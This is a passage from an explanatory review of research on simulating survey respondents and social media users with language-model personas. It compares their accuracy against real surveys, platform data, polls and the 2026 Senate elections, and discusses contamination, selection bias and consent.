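| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The richer personas roughly halved most of the distortions but did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games. The simulated people's opinions were still too consistent with one another, and effects were still nearly five times too large. A researcher who relied on such effects to plan an experiment would recruit far too few participants.

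In contrast to the mega-study, twins given interviews and survey answers matched their own person more often (73 percent of the time) than they matched a twin with no personal information (64 percent). Twins given only demographics matched their own person 61 percent of the time and the twin with no personal information 75 percent. The differences in accuracy between education and income groups also shrank, to about the size of the differences in people's own consistency. The questions probably account for most of the contrast with the mega-study. The two studies also used different models, but switching models improved the mega-study's results only a little.

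### Finding the relevant answers

If a twin works best when the record contains something close to the new question, picking out those parts of the record may help. Hwang and colleagues found that this helped on OpinionQA. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested it with newer models and a stricter separation between old and new answers.

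They used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. In their main test, the model saw 500 people's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 and predicted their answers to the panel's regular questions in 2023, on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics. The table gives the average percentage of a person's answers that the model predicted exactly with each persona. The two personas with selected answers also included the summary.

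| Persona | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – | – |
| 34 background facts | 50.7 | 48.6 | 51.5 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1 | 49.7 | 52.8 |
| With earlier answers selected by wording | 52.9 | 51.0 | 53.6 |
| With earlier answers selected by meaning | 53.1 | 51.0 | 53.4 |

Selecting relevant answers improved all three models' results by only about one point over the summary. The earlier answers in OpinionQA came from the same poll as the new question, but here they came from surveys on other subjects, so there were often fewer relevant answers to select.

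The personas were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and for people who usually give common answers. They were least accurate for people with unusual answers, for whom a twin would be most useful. The personas brought the overall distribution of the model's answers much closer to the human distribution, although some of that gain could come from varying the prompt, as in WorldValuesBench.

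Jia and colleagues also grouped the real respondents by similar answers, did the same for the simulated ones, and compared the two sets of clusters. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical clusters, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored between 0 and 0.011, and the other scored 0.133. A company that used these personas to sort its customers into types would get groups almost unrelated to the real ones.

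### When twins can replace some respondents

A twin that is a poor copy of a person may still save a researcher money if its predictions make an estimate from real answers more precise. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, call this statistical substitutability and test it with prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few real answers with many predictions.

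Suppose a researcher has real answers from *n* people, and twins of those people and of *N* others. The estimate of the population's average answer is

average real answer + λ × (average prediction for the *N* others − average prediction for the *n* people surveyed).

The part in brackets corrects for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance. If the people surveyed have twins that give unusually high answers, the sample probably leans high, and the correction lowers the estimate. Any constant error in the twins' answers cancels out because it appears in both averages. The researcher chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting λ to 0 ignores the twins.

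The largest possible reduction in the estimate's variance is

ρ² ÷ (1 + *n*/*N*),

where ρ is the correlation between twins and people, calculated across people. Accuracy does not appear in the formula. Of the predictions in the earlier example, those that were two points too low for everyone would be ideal here, and always predicting 5 would be useless.

The reduction in variance depends on the square of the correlation, so a weak correlation helps little. At the mega-study's correlation of 0.197, even an unlimited supply of twins would reduce the variance by less than 4 percent, making 100 real answers about as informative as 104. The correlation has to exceed 0.316 to make up for a sample that is 10 percent too small, and 0.7 to replace half of the sample.

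In an experiment, a treatment that raises both people's and twins' answers makes the two correlate, even if the twins contain no information about individuals. Wang and colleagues therefore use a harder test, the correlation among people who received the same treatment. In 12 comparisons from Twin-2K-500, using the original GPT-4.1-mini predictions, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. In 500 attempts for each comparison, they also removed 10 percent of the real answers and tried to recover the lost precision with twins, but never succeeded.

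Twins can reproduce an experiment's overall result without predicting each person's answers. One comparison tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, a fair match, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' within each treatment was 0.003. In the comparison with the highest correlation, the twins' overall effect was in the wrong direction.

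The researchers then tested newer models on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a subject on which personas should help. The error in the overall result fell from 44.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini to 23.3 with GPT-5.4, but the average correlation rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. Across all six models, the largest reduction in variance was 6.9 percent, and longer personas did not reliably improve the overall results.

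Attitude questions like those in the General Social Survey look more promising. If Park and colleagues' correlation of 0.64 applied here, twins could reduce the variance by up to 41 percent, although an ordinary correlation would probably be lower. But each twin is built from a long record that a real person has already provided. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and Toubia and colleagues paid $37 for the four waves. For a single survey, it would be cheaper to ask those people the question directly, so twins could save money only if a panel reused the same records for many later surveys.

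## Benchmarks built from social media posts and discussions

A digital twin requires a long record of one person, and collecting that record through interviews or questionnaires costs money. Many people have already written such a record in their public posts and comments. Several benchmarks use these posts as the persona and test whether a model can predict what the same person, or people like them, will write next. Unlike survey answers, the comments are unprompted, so they show what people choose to react to. People also aren't limited to a fixed set of options, so they can express sarcasm or partial agreement in their own words. However, researchers can't control who comments or be sure what a comment means.

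### Replies to CNN headlines

An early example is RFPN (Response Forecasting on Personas for News Media), which Sun, Li and colleagues introduced in *Measuring the Effect of Influential Messages on Varying Personas* (2023). They collected replies to CNN's breaking news account on Twitter from January 2017 to January 2019. The dataset has 13,357 replies by about 8,400 users to 3,847 headlines, so most users appear only once or twice. Each persona consists of a user's short profile and earlier tweets.

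Given a persona and a headline, the model predicts the reply's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), its intensity from 0 to 3, and its text. Sun and colleagues included sentiment and intensity because people can express the same reaction in many ways. Their best model often predicted the sentiment correctly but scored only 8.2 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share.

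For each user, Sun and colleagues kept only tweets older than that person's first reply in the dataset, because a later tweet about the same event could reveal the answer. This rule keeps such tweets out of the prompt, but newer models may have been trained on the public replies themselves.

A classifier and crowdworkers, rather than the people who wrote the replies, labelled direction and intensity. The classifier, trained on an older collection of tweets, labelled the roughly 11,000 training replies. For the other 2,380, three crowdworkers read each headline and reply, and the benchmark used the label that at least two of them chose. The workers agreed 81.3 percent of the time, so even a perfect forecast would lose some points because the labels are noisy.

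The next table combines results from three studies on the 1,039 test replies. BART is a small language model from 2019, trained here on the other replies. For the correlation, the intensity of a negative reply is a negative number, so the result reflects direction as well as strength.

| Predictor | Direction correct | Correlation for intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 43.4% | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted with the user's full history | 59.6% | 0.43 |
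| GPT-3.5 with Persona-DB | 62.7% | 0.48 |
| BART, headline only | 61.4% | 0.45 |
| BART, headline and profile | 59.0% | 0.49 |
| BART, headline and earlier tweets | 67.3% | 0.58 |
| BART, headline and both | 67.9% | 0.62 |
| SocialSense | 70.5% | 0.62 |

Earlier tweets helped BART a good deal, while the profile alone did not improve its accuracy on direction. Accuracy understates the benefit, because without a persona BART did badly on the less common directions. A fairer measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of replies called negative that really are) with recall (the share of negative replies that the model finds):

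F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Averaged over the three directions, BART's F1 rose from 0.46 with the headline alone to 0.63 with the full persona.

GPT-3.5 with a user's whole history did about as well as BART with no information about the user. With this many test replies, the margin of error is about three points. Sun and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's result by condensing each user's record with their method Persona-DB, described in the OpinionQA section.

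However, the comparison favours the trained models. The training set contains all but 286 of the headlines, so at least 557 of the 843 test headlines also appear in it with other people's replies. BART was mostly predicting answers to questions it had seen other people answer in training, which the SubPOP section showed to be easier than predicting answers to new questions.

SocialSense, from *Decoding the Silent Majority* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), adds a network of who follows whom, who replied to which headline, and which users seem to share values such as loyalty or tradition. It improved on text alone, but its accuracy fell to 62.6 percent for users who did not appear in training. RoBERTa, a text-only model, scored 65.3 percent overall and 55.2 percent for these users.

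### Predicting the comment itself

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, February 2026) compared the text of predicted and real comments rather than their sentiment labels. It used political discussions on X in English and German, and comments in Luxembourgish on the news site RTL. The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral. For each language, they trained on data from 3,800 users and tested on 650 others.

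The main persona was a list of up to 29 past exchanges, each consisting of a post or article and the user's reply. The model then had to write the user's next reply. Another persona was a biography that a larger model had written from the same exchanges. To compare meanings, software converted each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculated

distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|),

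where *u* and *v* are the lists for the real and the predicted reply. Identical lists give 0. The results for Llama in English also show how long its replies were relative to the real ones.

| Persona | Relative length, prompted | Relative length, fine-tuned | Distance, prompted | Distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 1.00 | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.91 | 0.94 | 0.513 | 0.407 |
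| Past exchanges | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.420 | 0.397 |

When prompted with the biography, the model wrote replies almost five times too long. Adding past exchanges corrected the length and cut the distance by almost a third. But a fine-tuned model with no persona did slightly better than a prompted model with both, so the exchanges probably helped the prompted model in large part by showing it what a reply on X looks like, which it could have learned from anyone's replies. After fine-tuning, the full persona reduced the distance by only 0.021, about a tenth of the total improvement from 0.615 to 0.397. Giving the model another user's exchanges, as Cao and colleagues gave theirs the wrong country, would have isolated the effect of the user's own exchanges more directly.

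Fine-tuning helped less in the other languages. With both kinds of persona, Llama's distance barely changed in German (0.509 to 0.504) and grew in Luxembourgish (0.579 to 0.605). In Luxembourgish, all three models' replies came closer to the right length but, by this measure, moved further from the content of the real comments. The languages are not directly comparable, though, because the Luxembourgish users were commenting on news articles on a moderated site.

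A generated reply can be a small distance from the user's own and still express the wrong opinion. One user answered "LOL" to a post about NASA declaring July the hottest month on record. The prompted Llama placed the record "in the land of make believe", at a distance of 0.26. The fine-tuned version wrote "LOL the Moon???", at a distance of 0.13. The first reply seems to express the user's scorn better, but the second shares the word "LOL" with the original.

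*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to judge whether a predicted response made the same points as the real one. Its benchmark, Humanual, has 216,000 responses from 26,000 users, including YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos, Reddit advice and replies to political blogs. Qwen3-8B averaged 9.5 out of 100. Training it to imitate real responses lowered the score to 6.5, because the model copied people's tone but frequently took the opposite side. Rewarding it for matching stance, emotion and similar traits raised the score to 13.2. It is unclear how low that is, because the same person would not write the same comment twice, and no retest measured how closely people would match their own earlier responses.

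### Matching a community instead of a person

Even if individual comments are this hard to predict, a model might still reproduce how a community behaves. *BluePrint* (Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6.8 million actions that 236,331 users of Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, took in March 2025, shortly before a Canadian federal election. Each persona is a cluster of users who write about similar things in similar ways. The model reads a thread and predicts what someone from the cluster does next. The paper counts 12 kinds of action, including liking, replying, following and blocking, though its table lists 13.

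Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on these data made its posts much more convincing. People asked to pick the human post from a pair were right 71.9 percent of the time against the most convincing model without fine-tuning and 56.0 percent against the best fine-tuned one, where guessing gives 50 percent. But F1 for predicting actions barely improved, from 0.33 to between 0.34 and 0.35. Follows make up 52 percent of the recorded actions, so a baseline that always predicts a follow would have been useful. Replies make up only 0.7 percent, although that share depends partly on which data the researchers collected. A benchmark made only of replies, like RFPN, may therefore leave out most of what people do on a network.

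In October 2026, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues released *Wiki-Talkie*, a collection of about 91,000 discussions in which Wikipedia editors argue over articles in German, English, Spanish, French or Italian. Four unnamed models wrote the next comment in a discussion. Fucci and colleagues mainly measured whether the models' comments as a whole matched the editors' comments in their mix of tones and purposes, such as criticising, asking for a change or reporting one.

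Past comments again worked better than descriptions. The models came closest to the human mix in all five languages when the prompt included 5 to 20 of the editor's comments. Profiles based on what editors had written about themselves, such as their profession and interests, generally made the generated text less like the real comment than using no persona did, apparently because the models added irrelevant personal details. Longer profiles did not help, which suggests that past comments don't work better just because they provide more text.

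The models were also too agreeable. They produced too few negative comments in every language and rarely used an extreme tone. They promised or requested changes more often than editors did, and reported completed changes less often.

Fucci and colleagues chose to score the population rather than individuals partly because faithful copies of individuals would make impersonation easier. This choice also makes success less informative, because a model could match the overall mix while attributing every complaint to the wrong editor. When they compared individual comments, the generated text was about as similar to the real text as unrelated sentences would be.

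### The people who don't reply

RFPN's designers hope that publishers will use such forecasts to estimate a message's effect and revise it before release. But the data contain only the reactions of people who chose to reply. Suppose 10,000 people see a headline, of whom 2,000 dislike it and 8,000 like it. If 5 percent of the first group and 0.5 percent of the second reply, the publisher gets 100 negative replies and 40 positive ones. In general,

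negative share of replies = *d* × *r* ÷ (*d* × *r* + *l* × *s*),

where *d* and *l* are the shares of readers who dislike and like the headline, and *r* and *s* are their reply rates. Here the result is 71 percent, although only 20 percent of readers disliked the headline. A model that predicted every reply perfectly would still mislead the publisher about the audience.

Researchers who collect replies usually don't know who saw the post and said nothing. Pollsters also lose people who don't answer, but they start from a random sample and can weight the results. *Decoding the Silent Majority* cites research finding that the most active quarter of Twitter users wrote 97 percent of tweets. The paper tests "lurkers" separately, defining them as users with fewer than 50 earlier posts, but all of them had replied to CNN at least once.

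Each platform introduces its own selection bias. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues warn that their Bluesky data probably lean left, may include bots, and omit the French-language half of a bilingual country's debate. Wiki-Talkie covers only registered editors whose user pages describe them, and its designers favoured women when choosing among these editors because there were too few, so the "population" in its scores does not represent Wikipedia's editors in general.

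One remedy is to assign posts to participants. For *iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025), 291 people in Britain each rated their reactions to about 50 Facebook news posts, including posts they might have scrolled past, and how likely they were to share each one. Details of the participants' background, personality and media habits explained 15.2 percent of the variation in how strongly they felt, slightly more than the posts did. Adding these details to the prompt raised a model's accuracy by up to seven percentage points, but it still predicted only about 40 percent of the seven-point ratings exactly. The participants were recruited through Prolific, so they aren't a random sample, and assigning posts doesn't capture the unprompted behaviour that makes social media data attractive.

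### Reading an opinion from a tone

RFPN's labels describe feelings rather than positions. Under a headline about senators passing a gun law, the reply "About time, you cowards" sounds angry but supports the law. An opponent's reply might sound equally angry, so correctly labeling both as negative would not show that they disagree. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) instead asks whether a Reddit user supports or opposes a named target, and explicitly tells the model not to confuse this with general sentiment. But the correct answers still come from a language model's reading of the user's message rather than the user's own account.

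Readers can agree with one another and still be wrong about the writer. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then gave the posts to other people and to five language models. Cohen's kappa between the writers' labels and the outsiders' ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The language models averaged an F1 of 0.40, against 0.32 for human readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race. RFPN's labels are probably more reliable than these outsiders' labels, because telling positive from negative is easier than choosing among 28 categories, but its 81.3 percent agreement measures only consistency among readers.

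Opinions inferred from posts also differ from those people give in surveys. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for 1,129 people on four subjects. Recall was high for people on both sides, but precision varied, so some people whose tweets seemed to take a side had not taken it in the survey. The researchers attribute the mismatches to opinions changing over time, surveys and tweets measuring different things, and errors by both respondents and annotators. A model that predicts someone's posts well may therefore predict their survey answers badly, even if the model itself is not flawed.

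### Consent and access

Most people in these datasets never agreed to take part, unlike survey respondents. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the X users had not consented to a model imitating them, and warn that 5 to 10 past exchanges may be enough for a convincing impersonation. Sun and colleagues planned to release pointers to tweets instead of the tweets, in line with Twitter's terms. This respects later deletions, but the test can shrink over time, and other researchers depend on the platform for access.

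Removing names offers limited protection because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence. Fucci and colleagues ask researchers to identify themselves before downloading Wiki-Talkie, and they remove editors' data on request. In BluePrint, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues replace exact times with relative order and give each user a new pseudonym in every thread, so that identifying someone in one thread doesn't expose the rest of their activity. The changing pseudonyms also prevent researchers from combining one person's posts across threads into a persona, so BluePrint can test models of communities but not digital twins.

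## Simulated polls set against real polls and elections

Real polls and elections are a more reliable test of simulated samples than replies to a headline, because good polls start from a random sample of the public and elections produce an official count.

Matching a poll and matching an election result are different tests. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. Only a survey can estimate the share of voters who would choose a candidate today, so when a simulated poll and a real one disagree, some of the error may be in the real one. Ballots can be counted, however, and Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model to predict a countable outcome, with or without interviews. A simulated sample could therefore be a reasonable way to forecast an election even if it measured nobody's opinion.

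### Voters rebuilt from the American National Election Studies

Argyle and colleagues (2023) made the early case for simulated voters in *Out of One, Many*. They took thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters, and wrote a short first-person description of each, covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and a few other details. Each description ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for. They then used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, to get the probabilities that each of the two main candidates' names would complete the sentence.

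| Election | Republican's share in the survey | Republican's share from GPT-3 | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

The overall shares were off by between one and six points, and not always in the same direction. The match on individual votes looks stronger than it is, because the persona included the person's party. Suppose 90 percent of voters lean towards a party, 93 percent of those vote for its candidate, and the rest split evenly. A rule that looks only at party then gets

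0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.887,

or 89 percent of votes right. GPT-3 did no better than this on the survey's voters. For people who leaned to neither party, it matched only 53 to 62 percent of votes, not far above a coin toss. The study still established something that was new at the time, which is that a model trained only to continue text had learned how party, ideology and the vote go together.

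Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT personas based on ANES respondents from 2016 to 2020 and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each persona felt towards various political and social groups. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the survey's, but its ratings varied less than people's. A researcher who used them to plan a real survey would therefore recruit too few people, because the number of respondents needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the simulated answers had half the standard deviation of human answers, the researcher would recruit a quarter of the people needed.

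Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how much warmer one kind of person feels towards a group than another kind does when their other traits are equal. Of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers, 48 percent differed significantly from those based on real answers. About a third of these had the wrong sign, so a trait that went with cooler feelings in the real answers could appear to go with warmer ones. Small changes in the prompt's wording altered the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A company can update a model without changing its name, which makes a simulated poll hard to repeat.

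According to Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026), later research has mostly cited Bisbee and colleagues as evidence that models reproduce overall public opinion well. But they also point out that the simulation did worse when the personas left out party and ideology, as one would expect if those two traits account for most of its accuracy.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

Most of the recent comparisons with new polls come from Verasight, an American firm that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. In its first test, simulated samples came within four percentage points of real results on frequently asked political questions, according to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. The error averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest.

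An overall figure can be accurate even when the subgroup figures are wrong, because errors can cancel. If a simulation puts support for a policy 10 points too high among Democrats and 10 points too low among Republicans, and the two groups are the same size, their combined figure is exactly right. Small human samples probably also account for some of the largest errors.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* says that the questions with small errors, such as Donald Trump's approval rating, were both frequently asked and highly polarised. Either feature could explain the small errors. A persona's party nearly determines its answer to a polarised question, as it did for the voters simulated with GPT-3. If the question is also asked often, the model was probably trained on many published results.

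In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe later experiments that copied methods popular in the industry. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 on the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help, and some made the answers worse.

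Morris and colleagues also increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000. In a real poll, ten times as many respondents would cut the sampling error by about two-thirds, but here the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Nearly all of it must therefore come from mistakes that the simulated people share, which adding more of them cannot average out. The usual margin-of-error formula would still give a much smaller margin for the larger sample, which would mislead a client who trusted it.

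If 6.7 points is an average absolute error, it is about the error expected from polling 36 randomly chosen people on an evenly divided question. Bang and colleagues reported a similar figure, estimating that the strongest model they tested on recent American polls was equivalent to 30 respondents.

Pew, whose panel supplied the questions for OpinionQA and SubPOP, ran its own experiment with digital twins. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Athena Chapekis, Aaron Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Results also varied by AI model. Black adults are a minority in any national sample, so noise in the human data might explain part of the error for them, but there are far too many Republicans for noise to explain the error for that group.

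The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of Pew's report. *Necessary for What?* (2026), a study of how much personal information simulated respondents need, notes that Pew drew only one answer per respondent, which can push a group towards unanimity. On OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 also pushed groups towards unanimity by concentrating its answers on the most common one.

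Pew, like Verasight, has an interest in the outcome, because it considers speaking to the public essential to measuring public opinion. But its results agree with those of academic researchers who don't sell surveys. Chen and colleagues, for instance, also found that simulated groups differed too much from one another.

### Results the model may already have read

If a poll's results were in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, even a close match with that poll is weak evidence that the model can predict people's answers. Pollsters publish their findings, journalists repeat them, and developers train models on much of this text.

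Training data can contaminate a benchmark even if it doesn't include the exact survey. A model trained on twenty polls of Trump's approval can roughly predict the next one, even if it has seen none of the researcher's questions. Published reports also break results down by party, race, age and education, the same traits that most personas contain, but they rarely include individual respondents' answers. Contamination therefore inflates scores for populations and groups more than scores for individuals.

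Questions asked after a model's training are a cleaner test because the model can't have memorized the answers. But they add a second problem, since opinion may have changed since the model was trained. A third kind of question avoids both memorization and changes in opinion.

| Question | Could the model have read the result? | Could opinion have moved since training? |
|---|---|---|
| Asked and published before training | Yes | No |
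| Asked before training, never published | No | No |
| Asked after training | No | Yes |

A drop in accuracy from the first row to the second would suggest that the model was relying on memory. A further drop in the third would show how outdated the model had become. Buyers of simulated polls want to know what people think now, so the third row is the closest to real use. But a failure there doesn't prove that earlier successes came only from recall.

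The 2020 election in the study by Argyle and colleagues belongs in the third row because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The model matched individual votes as well as it had for earlier elections, so it had not simply memorised them. But it was unlikely to do badly, since most people who voted in 2020 supported the same party as in 2016. Its error on the overall vote share, where a change in opinion would show, was the largest of the three elections.

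Some researchers look for contamination directly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, includes a memorisation probe and describes it as ruling out one form of leakage. That limited claim is appropriate, because a result can influence a model's predictions even when a probe shows that the model cannot recite it.

The same audit warns of a problem that would grow over time if someone published simulated answers as human survey data and developers trained new models on those answers. The simulations' flaws would become part of the supposed human record, so a researcher who later compared a model with that record would no longer see them.

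### Fourteen Senate races

The November 2026 midterm elections let researchers test a current model on results that did not exist when it answered. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a simulation of 14 competitive Senate races. The firm froze the simulation five weeks before election day.

Verasight started with a post-stratification frame, a table that divided the population into 21 million narrow types of people and recorded how many there were of each. It adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for how many Americans identify with each party. It then drew 1,000 personas per state from the table, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the probability that each would vote for each candidate. Verasight compared both the forecasts and the polling averages from the same day with preliminary returns.

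The score is the root-mean-square error in the two-party margin, the winner's lead over the other main candidate in percentage points:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted margin − actual margin)²).

Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. An error of 8 points in the margin is about 4 points in each candidate's share, because moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes.

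| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE in the margin | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Error left after removing the lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |

The last row follows from the first two, since

RMSE² = (average lean)² + (error left over)².

About two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the lean, which both methods shared to some extent. Subtracting each method's lean would have left the simulation less than a point worse than the polls. Nobody could have known the leans in advance, but this suggests that GPT-6 Sol was worse than the polls mainly at judging the national mood and only slightly worse at telling the states apart.

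Fourteen races is also a small sample. The two methods differ by one correctly called winner, and chance could produce a two-point gap in RMSE, especially since errors in the same election tend to run in the same direction. The result is good evidence that simulated voters did not beat polls in 2026, but weaker evidence that they will usually do worse.

The simulation was compared with polling averages, which pool several surveys and are usually more accurate than any one of them, so a campaign deciding whether to pay for a single poll faces a closer choice than the table suggests. However, the simulation also relied on Pew's interviews with real people to set the balance between the parties. Measuring what GPT-6 Sol itself contributed would require comparing the simulation with a simpler forecast from the same data, such as each state's 2024 result shifted by the change in party identification.

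Verasight also compared the simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll, a large survey of the real electorate. The simulation mostly got the direction of the differences between demographic groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but it made the differences too small. It did worst with young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. Party and past votes reveal least about these voters, and GPT-3 had also failed with independents.

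Simulated groups that differed too little from each other in the Senate test differed too much in Pew's. One likely reason is that Verasight used each persona's vote probabilities, while Pew drew a single answer per persona. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found exaggerated differences with both methods, though their questions were about social attitudes rather than candidates.

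### Toothpaste, and experiments nobody had published

The most favourable results come from outside politics. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Aslak and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated consumers on 57 surveys about personal care products, which Colgate-Palmolive had run and which had 9,300 human responses in total. PyMC Labs, the consultancy behind the method, builds such systems for clients, so it has a commercial interest in favourable results, the opposite of Verasight's.

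Asked to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product, the models mostly chose the middle. The researchers therefore had each simulated consumer reply in words, then used software to measure how similar the reply's meaning was to five reference statements, from a firm refusal to a firm intention to buy. Leaving out a small technical adjustment, the probability of rating *r* is

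p(*r*) = (*s*<sub>r</sub> − *s*<sub>min</sub>) ÷ Σ (*s*<sub>j</sub> − *s*<sub>min</sub>),

where *s*<sub>r</sub> is the similarity to statement *r* and *s*<sub>min</sub> the lowest of the five. Suppose the reply is "I'd probably try it if it wasn't too expensive" and its similarities are 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.10, which become 0, 9, 27, 45 and 18 percent after rescaling. A hesitant reply thus spreads its weight over several ratings.

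With this method, the correlation between the simulated and human consumers' average product ratings was 90 percent of the reliability of the human data. The researchers estimated that reliability by splitting the human respondents in two and correlating the two halves' average ratings across products. Dividing by this figure inflates the model's score, for the same reason that a digital twin can beat a retest. If the two halves correlate at 0.80, a predictor that gave every product's true average would correlate with either half at about 0.89 (√0.80) and score 112 percent.

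The paper also reports a similarity of more than 0.85 between the simulated and human distributions of ratings, measured as one minus the largest gap between their running totals. In the gun example from the first section, giving every answer an equal share would score 0.85, because the largest gap would be 15 points. The result shows that the method stopped the models from always choosing the middle rating, but it doesn't show that the simulated ratings closely match the human ones.

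The ranking of the products is the more useful result, because a company testing new toothpastes mainly wants to know which one to launch. The test is also less exposed to contamination than most political tests, because a company's internal surveys are unlikely to be in a model's training data (the second row of the contamination table). Without demographic details in the personas, the distributions still fitted well but the ranking became much worse, so the ranking depended on what the model had learned about different kinds of customers. The evidence covers one company and one kind of product, about which people's tastes are fairly predictable.

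*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that simulations have also predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. In the best-known such study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict 476 effects from 70 American experiments. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments whose results were unpublished when the model was trained, so memory can't explain the success.

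A high correlation means that the model ranked the treatments well by effect, but not that the predicted effects were the right size. This result is therefore consistent with that of Park and colleagues, whose interview-based twins produced effects nearly five times too large. A campaign could reasonably use such a simulation to discard the weakest of twenty messages before testing the others on people, but not to predict how many votes the best message would win.

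### A floor made of real answers

Companies often want simulated samples of groups that are expensive to survey, such as people without work or members of a small minority. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (December 2026), Ratto tested whether models can answer for such groups, using ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. Three leading models answered as personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

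Their answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. This baseline is harder to beat than assigning equal shares to all answer options, because it already reflects the public's overall opinion. To beat it, a model has to predict how groups differ from the average without cancelling the gain through errors about overall opinion.

The table illustrates the difference with an invented example in which three equally large education groups answer yes to a question at rates of 65, 70 and 75 percent.

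| Prediction | Less education | Middle | More education | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for yes and no | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20.0 |
| Survey average for every group | 70% | 70% | 70% | 3.3 |
| Right differences, 6 points too high | 71% | 76% | 81% | 6.0 |
| Right average, differences tripled | 55% | 70% | 85% | 6.7 |
| Right average, differences halved | 67.5% | 70% | 72.5% | 1.7 |

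The model in the third row knows exactly how the groups differ and beats equal shares easily, yet it loses to the survey average because its general level is off by six points. The model in the fourth row knows which group is more in favour but exaggerates the difference, and loses too. In general, if a model is *e* points too high or low for every group and multiplies the real differences by *k*, then

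average squared error = *e*² + (*k* − 1)² × *V*,

where *V* is the average squared distance of the groups from the survey average, which is also the floor's own squared error. Even with the right level, the model only ties with the floor if it doubles the real differences, and does worse if it exaggerates them further. With the right differences, it still loses once *e* exceeds √*V*. In the example √*V* is about 4 points, smaller than many of the errors that Verasight found on unfamiliar questions.

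A model that loses to this floor can still contain useful information about groups. Bang and colleagues' strongest model beat the national average on American subgroups, and did far better still when given the national result. Their polls and models were different from Ratto's, which may explain why Ratto's models did not beat the floor. Someone who can afford a small survey of the whole population could use a model to estimate how groups differ from the average. A company that has run no survey doesn't have the average to use instead of a model, so for it the floor is only a reason to be cautious about the model's estimates.

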